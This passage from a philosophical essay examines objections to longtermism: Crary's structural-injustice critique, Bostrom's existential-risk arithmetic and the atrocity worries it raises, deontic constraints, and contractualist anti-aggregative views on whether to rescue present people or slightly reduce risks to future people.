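Even so, a patient who doesn't get the drug gains little from having equal moral status. The same reasoning also applies within a country. Beckstead acknowledges that some people are not productive and that helping them "may have limited ripple effects", though he adds that it is often hard to tell in advance who they will be. Where it is easy to tell, as with someone who is severely disabled or near death, the reasoning counts against helping them, as Godwin's counted against saving the chambermaid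 from the fire. The comparison with nurses is also less reassuring than it looks, because vaccinating nurses first helps patients in the same epidemic, including many of those who wait, whereas a child who dies of malaria gains nothing from later inventions in a rich country.

### The institutions behind poverty

Beckstead takes it as given that workers in rich countries produce more, and does not discuss in the paragraph how this came about. The philosopher Alice Crary thinks effective altruists and longtermists systematically make this kind of omission. She developed the objection to effective altruism in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021) and extended it to longtermism in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*.

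Effective altruists tend to assess particular interventions, such as a medical treatment or a school program, by how much wellbeing each one adds. Crary argues that this draws money and attention away from political movements that might change the institutions keeping people poor, and so helps those institutions survive. She blames the method itself, arguing that people who add up wellbeing from a detached standpoint cannot properly recognize an injustice, because that requires knowing its history and how present institutions reproduce it.

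Her main example is climate change. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions, all of which leave the economic system much as it is. The harm from climate change falls mostly on racialized and Indigenous groups, whom earlier injustices have left vulnerable. MacAskill calls the damage that warming could do to poor tropical countries a "colossal injustice", but Crary objects that he treats it as something that may happen later and sets aside the question of how to respond. Beckstead's added note doesn't satisfy her either, because he hasn't disavowed the reasoning that led to his conclusion.

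Crary edited the 2023 collection *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* with Carol Adams and Lori Gruen. A reviewer of the book describes the dispute as one between effective altruists, who choose reform, and the contributors, who favor revolution. Chappell replies to the three editors that if the evidence suggests that trying to change institutions would do more good than safer options, effective altruists should support the attempt. If it doesn't, he argues, the critics have no good reason to think the attempt is a better choice.

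The evidence need not come from controlled trials. Someone who thinks civil rights activism greatly improved society can cite its record to support similar activism now. Adams, Crary and Gruen say that effective altruists cannot quantify long-standing structural injustices. Chappell replies that effective altruists already make rough estimates of how bad human extinction would be, and he sees no reason why the harms of racism should be harder to estimate. He also rejects the inference that supporting a harmful institution must do more harm than good, because even democracy causes some suffering and replacing a flawed institution may be too costly or risky.

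*Alice Crary's Bad Criticisms Of Effective Altruism*, a post hostile to Crary on the movement's online forum, says that effective altruists worked on reforming foreign aid and remittances, and pushed for criminal justice reform until they found it less effective than the alternatives. This is evidence against the claim that they ignore institutions. It also shows what Crary dislikes about their method, since they dropped a campaign for justice once other work seemed to do more good for the money.

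Chappell's dilemma shows that nothing in effective altruism rules out radical political change. But "more good" in the dilemma means more wellbeing, and Crary thinks that whether an action is right depends partly on whether it makes relationships more just. Someone who agrees with her can favor spending money to repair an injustice while admitting that the money would produce more wellbeing elsewhere.

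Chappell suggests a compromise in which such people first meet their special obligations to remedy injustice, provided these are limited, and then do as much good as they can with what remains. His example is Americans who put protecting their compatriots from racism ahead of protecting Nigerians from malaria, though he adds that neglecting the global poor might itself be unjust. The compromise works less well if the obligation is to the global poor. If rich countries owe compensation for colonialism, the debt could easily exceed everything effective altruists have to give, and little would remain for the far future.

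He also warns that a critic who talks a donor out of giving $50,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities causes about ten deaths a year. This is a serious argument for giving to the global poor, but it is not a defense of longtermism. A donor who moves the same $50,000 from those charities to AI safety also saves about ten fewer lives a year, and must justify this by the expected benefit to future people.

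### What we owe the present poor

Justice requires giving people what they are due, whatever effects they will go on to have. Someone who steals $5,000 from a farmer must repay the farmer, even if an engineer would do more good with the money. Likewise, if governments or companies in rich countries helped to make people poor, they owe those people something, even if repaying them would have only small side effects. Beckstead could agree, since he compares consequences and leaves justice aside.

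The duty to repay is less secure if a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Most people would let the thief delay repayment if the $5,000 were needed that day to save a stranger's life. But if saving one life can justify a delay, the trillion expected lives on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate seem able to justify never repaying. A defender of justice who rejects this conclusion has to explain why saving an identifiable stranger can override the debt when a tiny chance of helping a vast number of people cannot.

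Under contractualism, the moral theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if we cannot justify it to others. The research organization Rethink Priorities argues that contractualism generally favors helping very poor people alive today over protecting future people, even when protecting future people has the higher expected value. A child with malaria can object very strongly to being left to die, and this gives the child a claim to help even if nobody caused the child's poverty.

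Duties of justice do not rule out longtermism. A duty to repair a wrong falls on those who committed it or profited from it, and has little bearing on what other donors should do. Future people may also have claims of justice, such as claims against those who are warming the planet. Crary herself credits social movements with having long fought for "a just and livable future".

The spare drug is a harder case for longtermists, because the cost is the same in both countries. If the manufacturer had tested the drug on people in the poor country and promised them access to it, justice would require sending it there, even if the other patient were a brilliant inventor. If neither patient had a special claim, drawing lots would give them an equal chance. Someone who decided by the wider effects of saving each patient, and accepted Beckstead's view of those effects, would choose the patient in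 the rich country every time.

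## Harming people now to reduce the risk of extinction

A donor who funds AI safety instead of malaria nets lets people die whom the money could have saved, but doesn't kill them. Torres makes the more alarming charge that longtermist reasoning could justify killing people, or spying on them, for the sake of future generations. The charge rests largely on a few lines of arithmetic in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

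### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom assumes temporal neutrality and the total view, and uses two estimates of how many lives there could be. The smaller, 10¹⁶, assumes a billion people living on Earth at any one time, and is the one used in the calculation that Thorstad criticizes. The larger is 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, which could exist if future minds run on computers spread across the reachable universe. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being right.

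| | Earth only | With digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Possible future lives | 10¹⁶ | 10⁵² |
| Chance given to the estimate | not reduced | 1% |
| Cut in existential risk | a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) | a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰) |
| Expected lives, multiplied out | 10⁸ | 10³⁰ |
| Expected lives, as Bostrom states them | 10⁸ | 10²⁰ |

Bostrom's Earth-only multiplication is correct, but his other result is too low by a factor of ten billion. He puts the value at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰. But 1% of 10⁵² is 10⁵⁰, and a 10⁻²⁰ share of that is 10³⁰.

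The slip doesn't weaken his argument, since the correct figure supports it even more strongly. But it is unsettling that an error of this size makes no difference to the conclusion, which depends almost entirely on the estimate of 10⁵². Someone would prefer saving a billion people for certain only if they thought that estimate had less than a one in 10²³ chance of being correct, and nobody can judge probabilities that finely. The worry about fanaticism is far more serious here than it was for AI safety and bed nets.

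Bostrom concludes tentatively that one "might" argue that even the tiniest cut in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. He adds that saving a billion people would almost certainly matter more for its effect on existential risk, good or bad, than for the benefit to the people saved. By the same reasoning, with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, killing a million people would count as a net gain if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in ten billion.

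Bostrom also points out that the world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on a graph of world population over the past century. In earlier work he called such catastrophes "mere ripples", a phrase Torres used as the title of a short book against longtermism. Bostrom calls these events horrible, but argues that imagining something a bit worse than the Holocaust gives no idea of how bad extinction would be. He quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the second difference was very much greater, because only the war that kills everyone ends a history that might go on for a billion years.

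Someone can agree with Parfit and still regard a war that kills 99% of humanity as an unspeakable disaster. But on the Earth-only estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives, which is more than the roughly 8 billion people such a war would now kill.

### From arithmetic to atrocity

In the Current Affairs essay, Torres argues that longtermists reduce morality to a numbers game and so give themselves a "moral excuse" to downplay future atrocities on the scale of the Holocaust. Torres also told the magazine Farsight that the almost infinite value longtermists see in the far future can justify radical policies now.

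The mathematician Olle Häggström devised the best-known example. In his scenario, the head of the CIA tells the US president that an unidentified person somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who followed Bostrom's arithmetic might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. On the Earth-only estimate, this would save ten billion expected lives, about 120 times the population of Germany. Häggström is broadly sympathetic to longtermism and meant the example as a warning against taking such calculations too literally.

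Surveillance is easier to imagine, because a government could introduce it gradually. If a single person could one day build a weapon that ends civilization, watching everybody all the time would seem a small harm compared with the risk. Bostrom has discussed both worldwide surveillance and preemptive force as possible protections, though discussing them does not amount to recommending them.

Torres also fears that longtermists will neglect people alive today. Current Affairs quotes Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, who said that climate change won't be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". This is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because someone can doubt that warming would end humanity and still want governments to spend far more on stopping it, as many longtermists do. Bostrom's writing supports Torres's concern better. He proposes a rule called maxipok, under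 which altruists should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and he warns them not to "fritter" their efforts away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Those projects would presumably include much of what people do for the sick and the poor.

### Constraints that might give way

Longtermists reply that hardly any of them rely on the sum alone. Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb and says it cannot be absolute, because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom, but argues that they do not apply to newer versions of longtermism from Toby Ord and from Greaves and MacAskill.

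Greaves and MacAskill ask whether longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution helped to make the world more liberal and democratic. They think it would not, partly because constraints against such serious harms are plausibly absolute, or nearly so.

*Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* contrasts killing one innocent person to give their organs to three others, which seems plainly wrong, with killing one to avert a global catastrophe and save billions, which seems much less clearly wrong and may even be required. Many philosophers therefore hold a moderate view, on which reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons to benefit them but can still be outweighed.

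Suppose someone accepts a moderate constraint against killing, on which killing one person is justified only if it saves more than a thousand. In ordinary life this protects people very well, because such choices almost never come up. But on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, cutting the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000 saves a billion expected lives, which would be enough to justify killing almost a million people. The constraint protects people reliably only while enormous stakes are rare, and longtermists believe that many of our current decisions have enormous stakes.

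Longtermists can avoid this result by treating expected lives differently when deciding whether to kill. Greaves and MacAskill suggest something like this when they say that a high expected value is not enough to justify breaking a serious constraint. Police may shoot a man who is about to set off a bomb, but they may not shoot everyone with a one-in-a-million chance of being a bomber, however big the bomb. Häggström's president would be in the same position as the police in the second case. This is a sensible view, and donors who hold it can use expected value to guide their giving without having to accept mass killing. But they have to give up the idea that expected value is the right guide to every important decision.

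### Whether atrocities would backfire

Another common reply is that atrocities are also bad in the long run. Greaves and MacAskill argue that there is almost always some other way to achieve a similar long-term benefit, and that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. Mass killing also makes the world more volatile. In Häggström's example, a nuclear attack on Germany could well start a war that raised the risk of extinction by much more than one in a million.

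All this is probably true, but it makes the safety of people alive today depend on a forecast. The Germans are safe because bombing them would have bad effects later, and that reason would disappear if the president's advisers became confident that no one would retaliate. The forecast would also have to be impossibly precise, since on the Earth-only estimate a one-in-ten-billion change in extinction risk matters as much as a million deaths. Nobody can tell whether a given massacre would raise or lower the risk by that amount.

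Longtermists could use this ignorance to argue against atrocities. People who killed for the sake of a better future have often been badly wrong about what would follow, so longtermists might do more good by never committing atrocities than by calculating the consequences each time. This argument is much better than a forecast about one particular massacre, because it requires only that such calculations tend to go wrong, and there is plenty of historical evidence that they do.

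It still gives an odd account of why massacres are wrong. The people of Germany have a complaint against being killed that doesn't depend on how well anyone has predicted the future. A government that thought its forecasts were unusually good would also have a reason to make an exception for itself, and only a constraint that holds regardless of the forecast rules this out.

### From value to duty

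Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 paper moved from axiological to deontic strong longtermism by relying on what Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls the Stakes Principle. According to this principle, when a great deal is at stake, constraints and personal prerogatives tend to be insignificant in comparison, so we ought to do whatever is best. A prerogative is a permission to give your own interests more weight than they have from an impartial point of view. If constraints, like prerogatives, become less significant as the stakes rise, Torres has good reason to worry.

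The 2021 version of the argument is much more careful.

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious constraint applies and the personal prerogatives involved are comparatively minor, we ought to choose a near-best option.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.
3. So in those decisions we ought to choose a near-best option.

If every near-best option is also near-best for the far future, as axiological strong longtermism holds, then deontic strong longtermism follows. The argument overrides only minor prerogatives, and its first premise doesn't apply to an option that would violate a serious constraint. Greaves and MacAskill allow that torture might always be wrong, and that saving your own child might always be permissible. Lesser constraints can still yield, and they mention, by contrast, Kant's notorious view that you may not lie even to save a friend's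 life.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that high stakes override prerogatives by appealing to wartime, when people may lose their usual permission to enjoy luxuries, live with their families or avoid danger. The example is less clear than they suggest, because soldiers often act out of loyalty to their country or comrades, and people make similar sacrifices in conflicts where much less is at stake.

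The longtermist argument for reducing the risk of extinction applies more easily to sacrifices of our own interests than to harming others, because people can give up their own interests but have no such authority over anyone else's. A donor who cancels a holiday to fund pandemic research gives up something of her own, while a government that kills someone to reduce the risk of extinction takes what belongs to that person.

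To support premise 2, Greaves and MacAskill rely mainly on the choices of where to give a fixed amount of money and which career to pursue. Neither choice normally requires harming anyone. They are less sure how much a person or a society should give up in total. Even if there is a limit on the sacrifice morality can demand, they think rich societies are far below it.

Mogensen doubts that high stakes create duties even when no one is harmed. He borrows Scanlon's case of Jones, who is trapped in a television transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. Many people think we should rescue him however many people are watching, even though enough small enjoyments might together outweigh his relief. Leaving Jones there breaks no constraint against harming, so the case also counts against premise 1 of the later argument.

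Mogensen's main objection concerns future people whose existence depends on what we do. In one example, Hiroko can conceive now and have a child who will be blind, or wait a year and have a different child who will be sighted. It seems permissible for her to have a blind child when the alternative is no child, and to have no child when the alternative is a sighted one. Mogensen therefore sees no good explanation for why she would be forbidden to conceive now, even if waiting would be better. She would still be free to choose either option if she faced the same choice repeatedly, even though the total value at stake could grow without limit. Likewise, improving the lives of far-future people might be better without being a duty.

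Greaves and MacAskill reply that this argument would also undermine the case for climate policy, which changes who will be born too. Yet governments clearly ought to act on climate change. The reply is strong, although a critic could base some climate duties on harm to people already alive.

The philosopher Charlotte Unruh objects on different grounds, arguing that the duty to help others is limited. We must help often enough, but we needn't always do the most good, even when we could do so with little sacrifice. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* replies with the example of a button that sends a robot lifeguard to save a drowning person. Refusing to press it just because one is committed to promoting music would be indecent. If a second button supported the arts and we could press only one, some might think it permissible to choose the arts over saving one life, but surely not over stopping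 a genocide. It is therefore hard to believe that the stakes don't affect our freedom to choose causes. But stopping a genocide would certainly benefit people who are in danger now, while most longtermist projects offer only a small chance of a benefit.

### Killing, endangering and failing to save

Suppose a government moves $1 billion from malaria nets to AI safety, and about 250,000 people die whom the nets would have saved. Now suppose it could achieve the same reduction in risk only by killing 250,000 people. On the restricted estimate, each policy results in 250,000 deaths and an expected gain of a billion lives. Someone who accepts firm constraints against killing must reject the second policy but can allow the first, in which the government withholds help it might have given but does not cause the malaria.

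Such a person can also explain why adding more future people makes no difference. On the usual view, the good that would come of an atrocity is a reason to commit it, but the constraint outweighs that reason. According to *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, the philosopher David Wiggins held that there is no such reason, because the duty to help others doesn't extend to acts that violate prior duties. Increasing the number of future lives at stake from 10¹⁶ to 10⁵² then changes nothing. The drawback is that the duty to help would give us no reason to kill one innocent person even if this were certain to save billions.

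Most real policies fall between killing people and failing to help them. Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022) discusses laboratories that study deadly pathogens to prepare for future pandemics, and could leak one before a treatment exists. Suppose such a laboratory has a 1% chance of a leak that would kill a million people, and its research lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. The expected death toll from a leak is then 10,000, and the expected gain from the research, on the restricted estimate, is a million lives.

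An absolute ban on endangering others can't settle this, since it would also forbid driving. A defender of constraints would ask whether the people exposed had agreed to the risk, whether they stood to benefit, and whether researchers could learn the same thing more safely. The answers may not be encouraging. Carnegie Council cites the biosecurity expert Filippa Lentzos, who points out that no rule requires countries to report these laboratories internationally. The Council also asks who decides which people make sacrifices, and warns that AI companies could use distant benefits to make present harms look worth enduring.

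Greaves and MacAskill recommend pandemic research, among other things. Funding a laboratory for this research might put people at risk, whereas funding better hospitals does not. Each longtermist project therefore has to be checked separately for whether it violates a serious constraint.

But constraints on harming don't protect people who only need help. Torres imagines an altruist choosing between two red buttons. One would save a billion living people from electrocution, and the other would reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe by an almost negligible amount. Bostrom's arithmetic implies that the altruist should press the second. That would be appalling, but the altruist would not have killed anyone, so our objection has to rest on a duty to rescue people that isn't overridden by a larger number of expected future lives.

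## Rescuing one person now or slightly lowering the risk to many later

A duty to rescue that holds even when very large numbers of future lives are at stake would explain why Torres's altruist should save the billion people from electrocution. Such a duty is easier to look for in a case where only one life is in immediate danger.

Suppose a donor can pay for only one of two things. The first is an operation for a child who will otherwise die. The second is a safety measure that will lower the chance of an early death by one in ten million for each of a billion people living a thousand years from now. Assume for now that the operation is sure to work, and that the future people will exist whatever she does.

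A billion times one ten-millionth is 100, so the safety measure saves 100 lives in expectation and the operation saves one. Someone who goes by expected value should choose the safety measure, even if the money could instead pay for operations on 99 children.

Many people would still cure the child. The child will die without the cure, while each future person would at most be spared a one-in-ten-million risk of death. That is roughly the risk of dying on a short drive, and hardly anyone thinks you may let a child die to avoid a short drive.

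### Adding up claims

A billion tiny claims can outweigh the child's only if aggregation is allowed, which means adding up many people's benefits or harms so that together they can outweigh one person's. Emma Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a driverless train about to run over an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it with a lever, but then every passenger will be slightly late. With enough passengers, the delays add up to more harm than one death. Yet it seems wrong to let the train hit the man, however many passengers there are. Scanlon's case of Jones in the transmitter room works the same way.

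Critics of aggregation also explain this by pointing out that nobody suffers the sum of the delays. The worst that happens to any passenger is arriving a few minutes late. Because people are separate, a total that no one experiences seems a poor reason to let someone die. Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, argues instead that respecting people as separate requires us to hold that torturing five people to death is five times as bad as torturing one. That is a good reason to count people who suffer equal harms, but it doesn't show that enough short delays are together as bad as a death.

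In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Karri Heikkinen (2022) sorts moral views by whether some number of smaller harms can outweigh one larger harm. A large enough number always can on fully aggregative views, but never on non-aggregative views, where we should always meet the strongest single claim. On views that allow limited aggregation, the answer depends on how similar the harms are. Saving ten people from severe disability can take priority over saving one from death, but curing any number of headaches cannot. Heikkinen calls all views that reject or limit aggregation "anti-aggregative".

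Scanlon's contractualism is the best-known of these views. It holds that an act is right only if it is permitted by a principle that no one could reasonably reject. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* explains how two restrictions keep large totals from deciding what is right. First, people may complain about a principle only because of what it does to them, not because it lowers total wellbeing. Second, each complaint has to stand alone, so the donor compares complaints in pairs, and a billion weak complaints are no stronger than one.

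But the future people's complaints are about a risk, and contractualists disagree about how to measure those.

### Judging by each person's chances

On the ex ante view, the strength of a person's complaint is the difference the choice makes to their expected wellbeing, judged before the outcome is known. The operation takes the child from certain death to survival, while the safety measure improves each future person's chance of survival by one in ten million. The child's complaint is therefore about ten million times as strong as any future person's. It outweighs each of theirs when compared one by one, and would do so even if there were a trillion trillion future people.

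Limited aggregation leads to the same verdict unless a one-in-ten-million risk of death is similar enough to certain death for the two to compete. Curran argues that it is not, using an idea from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve that a harm to me can compete with a harm to you only if I may let you suffer yours to avoid mine. I may let a stranger die to avoid becoming paralyzed, but not to avoid a headache. Curran then imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a road with poor visibility. If he crosses, there is a very small chance that a car will kill him. Most people think he has to cross. If they are right, a tiny risk of death is like a headache in that it cannot compete with the child's death, and no number of such risks can outweigh the child's claim.

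Harry's case is less decisive than it looks, because it involves only one rescuer. If saving one child required a billion people each to run a one-in-ten-million risk of dying, about 100 of them would die. It is far from obvious that they should all cross the road.

A case that Heikkinen simplifies from the philosopher Johann Frick gives the ex ante view better support. A million children will die unless they all receive the same vaccine. One vaccine leaves every child with a 1% risk of death. The other kills 10,000 children who are known to carry a certain gene and protects the rest. Ten thousand children die either way, but it seems much worse to choose the vaccine that is certain to kill particular children. An ex ante contractualist can explain why, since the first vaccine exposes no child to more than a 1% risk.

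The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished identified lives from statistical ones. An identified victim is a known person in danger, such as a child who needs an operation. Statistical victims are people a policy will predictably save, though nobody can say in advance who they are. Ex ante contractualists tend to put identified victims first, because each of them faces a high risk of death.

Giving priority to the person at greatest risk can seem arbitrary. In *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, Curran (2022) describes a choice about five doses of a medicine. One sick patient will almost certainly die without all five. The same doses would protect five healthy people, exactly one of whom will otherwise catch the disease. Beforehand, the patient's complaint against going without the medicine is about five times as strong as any healthy person's. But if the disease kills whoever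 catches it, one person dies either way, and being unable to identify the healthy victim in advance seems a poor reason to let them die.

### Judging by what someone will suffer

On the ex post view, we consider the complaints of the people who will in fact suffer, whoever they turn out to be. With the five doses, each side has one complaint of death, so the options tie. In the donor's case, the verdict depends on how the billion risks are correlated.

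Suppose the danger is a food additive that kills one person in ten million, and the safety measure removes it. Because each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, the donor can be almost certain that between 70 and 130 people will die if she doesn't pay for the measure. Each of them has as strong a complaint as the child does. Scanlon and many other contractualists think that when complaints are equally strong we should save the greater number, so in this case the donor should protect the future people.

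Suppose instead that the danger is an asteroid that would kill all billion people or none of them, and the money lowers the chance of an impact by one in ten million. The safety measure still saves 100 lives in expectation, but there is no possible outcome in which exactly 100 people die. Each of the billion people has a complaint of death, which Curran discounts by 99.99999%, the chance that the money makes no difference. Compared one at a time with the child's complaint, each of these discounted complaints is weaker.

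| How the donor decides | Separate risks (the additive) | A shared risk (the asteroid) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Protect the future people | Protect the future people |
| Ex ante complaints | Cure the child | Cure the child |
| Ex post complaints | Protect the future people | Cure the child |

Someone who accepts limited aggregation might hope to add up the billion discounted complaints. Curran thinks this would be disrespectful to the child. In the additive case, the donor can tell the child's parents that about 100 other people would have died. She can't say this in the asteroid case, because almost certainly nobody would have died. She could only say that she was unwilling to run that risk with a billion lives. The two sides' main disagreement is over whether this is a good enough justification.

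The ex post view also has awkward results. Curran describes a million people, exactly one of whom will die of a disease unless they all take a pill that causes nausea. Given those odds, each person would be better off running the one-in-a-million risk than feeling sick. But one person's complaint about dying outweighs any one person's complaint about nausea, so an ex post contractualist has to give everyone the pill, even though nobody has a self-interested reason to want it.

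### What this does to longtermism

The dangers that longtermists worry about most, such as AI, pandemics and asteroids, are largely shared. In Curran's main example, a philanthropist can save ten patients or fund AI research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a disaster that would kill 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation. Curran argues that on anti-aggregative views the philanthropist must treat the patients, whether he judges complaints ex ante or ex post. If so, funding the research would be wrong rather than merely optional.

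If we can hardly affect a disaster in the far future, each person's complaint is weak even when the disaster is very likely, because the complaint's strength depends on the difference we can make.

Some longtermist projects have more reliable effects, but the benefit to each person tends to be small. If research brought human progress forward by five years, many later people might be slightly better off, but none much better off. Heikkinen gives the example of Lisa, who has a million dollars from a will to spend on medical treatment. She can save one life now, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over hundreds of years. Strong longtermism seems to favor the foundation, though Heikkinen notes that the 2021 version may not cover money that comes with restrictions. On anti-aggregative views, Lisa should save the life.

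Heikkinen finds it hard to imagine how we could provide large and nearly certain benefits in the far future. There may be exceptions. If storing nuclear waste more carefully would prevent a leak that was otherwise almost sure to kill people in a thousand years, those people's complaints would be as strong as the child's. But few projects longtermists fund are like that.

Greaves and MacAskill point out that anti-aggregative views are most plausible as views about duty, and so do not count against axiological strong longtermism. The donor can agree that it would be better to protect the future people. Heikkinen replies that this judgment has little practical use for her if she is required to cure the child, because she is then not permitted to act on it.

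Heikkinen traces the conflict to the Stakes Principle, which holds that high stakes can override ordinary duties. We may lie to a murderer to save ten people, each of whom has a stronger claim to be saved than the murderer has to the truth. But it seems wrong to leave one person to die in order to prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe, even though the total benefit might be enormous. The principle is much more convincing when at least some of the people who benefit have a great deal at stake individually.

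### Vaccines and volcanoes

The main argument against anti-aggregative views is that they rule out too much. Many public health programs, including malaria nets, slightly lower the risk to each of a large number of people. Suppose a net costs $5 and protects one child. At $4,000 per life saved, 800 nets prevent one death, so each child's risk of dying falls by 1 in 800. A strict ex ante contractualist would have to choose an operation for one dying child over nets that would save a thousand children. The case for vaccinating people against a rare disease would be even weaker on this view, because each person's risk would fall by less.

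Frick avoids this by treating the strongest complaint as only one part of what makes an act right, so that enough statistical lives can outweigh it. Heikkinen thinks some such compromise is necessary. In his second main example, Sarah can give a million dollars to GiveDirectly, which would provide cash to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of AI. Heikkinen thinks that on the most plausible anti-aggregative views she should choose the households, but because of the compromise he has to stipulate that the AI research doesn't have an overwhelmingly higher expected value.

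Allowing numbers to sometimes outweigh the strongest complaint is a large concession. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, spending on AI safety saves about 40 trillion times as many expected lives as spending the same money on bed nets. A longtermist who trusts that estimate will think the numbers outweigh the child's complaint. The compromise protects the child only if the estimate is wrong, or if there is a limit to how much tiny chances can add up to.

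Vaccines and nets mostly prevent separate deaths, and someone will certainly die without them, so they are easier to defend ex post than measures against a shared disaster. Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. The government can pay either for an engineering project that makes the city safe or for treatment that saves one patient. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, and a government that neglected it would seem badly irresponsible. Yet the reasoning that favored the child over the asteroid measure also favors treating the patient.

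Curran suggests that a contractualist could judge a whole program of disaster protection together. If a government paid for 5,000 such projects against unconnected disasters, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one saved a city. The government could then tell the patient that, without the program, others would very probably have died. If each project had only a one-in-ten-million chance, like the donor's, it would take about 23 million independent projects to reach 90%. Curran adds that we know how to protect people from many natural disasters, so the protection will probably save someone if we wait long enough, but we often don't know whether our efforts to help the far future will work at all.

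Curran admits that the solution is incomplete. A program with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth funding, but a complaint of death discounted by 30% is weaker than the patient's, so a contractualist could justify funding it only by allowing some aggregation. The solution could also justify a useless project just because the project is part of a useful program.

Longtermists can reason the same way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and all the world's safety work would halve it. Judged as a single program, that work raises each person's chance of survival by five percentage points, a far greater benefit than being spared a headache. Curran's argument is thus much weaker against people who think the danger is great and controllable. However, the strongest complaints would then come from people living when the disaster struck, and if it struck soon, that would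 include most people alive today.

Curran does not think this refutes longtermism, since someone could equally conclude that anti-aggregative views are false because they neglect catastrophes. Curran finds it plausible both that we must save the man on the track and that we may try to prevent disasters, but suspects that no moral theory can consistently allow both.

### Votes and carbon emissions

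In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill argued that we clearly have a duty, at least sometimes, to do things whose expected benefit to any other particular person is tiny. Their examples included voting, joining an important protest, fighting in the Second World War and reducing one's carbon footprint.

Heikkinen replies that on the more plausible anti-aggregative views, small claims are disregarded only when they compete with much larger ones. You may well have a duty to vote, but you shouldn't walk past a dying person to reach the polling station. He adds that everyone, including people who accept full aggregation, has difficulty explaining why a single act matters when only many acts together make a noticeable difference.

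This works well for a voter, who rarely has to leave anyone to die, but less well for a government, whose spending on cutting emissions competes with spending on hospitals. A better answer for climate policy is that much of the harm from warming comes from many separate heat waves, floods and failed harvests. A government that cuts emissions a great deal can therefore be confident of saving some lives, even though it can't name the people it saves. An ex post contractualist can support this without supporting every project that offers a minute chance of preventing a single global collapse.

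### When the harm is death

Longtermists can also object that future people's claims shouldn't be compared to headaches, because anyone the asteroid killed would lose as much as the child. Perhaps we should first ask whether the harms are similar in size, and only then discount for probability. A billion deaths are serious enough to compete with one, so the donor would multiply them by one in ten million, get 100 expected deaths, and protect the future people.

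Curran replies with the case of a new flight path that would make many journeys much shorter but create a tiny risk that a falling plane kills the only inhabitant of a remote island. If we compare the size of the harms before considering their probability, the passengers' convenience can't compete with a death, however unlikely, and the new route would be wrong. We would also have to give up almost everything else that carries a small risk to someone. This reply is strong because it shows that probability has to affect which claims can compete.

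Heikkinen considers whether longtermists who accept limited aggregation should focus on suffering risks, the risks of futures with intense suffering on a vast scale. People in such a future would have as much at stake as anyone alive now. Curran similarly allows that future people's claims might be stronger if we expect them to be very badly off. But the chance of helping any one of them would usually still be tiny, so an ex ante contractualist might also reject efforts to reduce these risks. Heikkinen thinks longtermists would do better to argue for full aggregation than to shift their focus to suffering risks, since that shift could mean giving up on preventing extinction.

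### People who might never exist

The future people in the donor example would exist in any case, but if humanity died out, most of the people longtermists hope to protect would never be born. On a contractualist view, people can object only on their own behalf, and someone who never exists has no interests to base an objection on. The people killed in the catastrophe would therefore have very strong complaints, while the trillions who might have come after them would plausibly have none, much as on person-affecting views.

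Heikkinen concedes more to longtermists by supposing that coming into existence is a benefit. But he thinks it is plausibly a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty. People who might exist would then have weaker claims than the very poor, even before considering our small chance of affecting them.

A longtermist might answer that we have a duty to make the world better that doesn't depend on anyone's claim. Floris (2026) distinguishes such an undirected duty from directed duties, which we owe to particular people, and asks whether people in the distant future already have the moral status needed for us to owe them anything. Curran grants that future people have full claims, so the argument doesn't depend on the answer. Curran also sets aside the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect who is born.

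### A limited duty to help

*Against a Duty to Make the Future Go Best* (Unruh 2026) rejects the duty that deontic strong longtermism requires. Unruh thinks the duty to help is limited, so the donor may cure the child even if protecting the future people would be better. The donor may also choose the future people, whereas Curran argues that on anti-aggregative views the donor must cure the child. Unruh's position is easier to accept because it doesn't condemn anyone for working on asteroid defense, but it gives the child no special claim to the money.

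Unruh also argues, in *On our special relationship with future generations*, that we have special responsibilities to future people because we bring them into existence, which isn't true of people in a faraway galaxy. This gives us a reason to take long-term effects seriously in politics and business, but not a duty to produce the best possible future.

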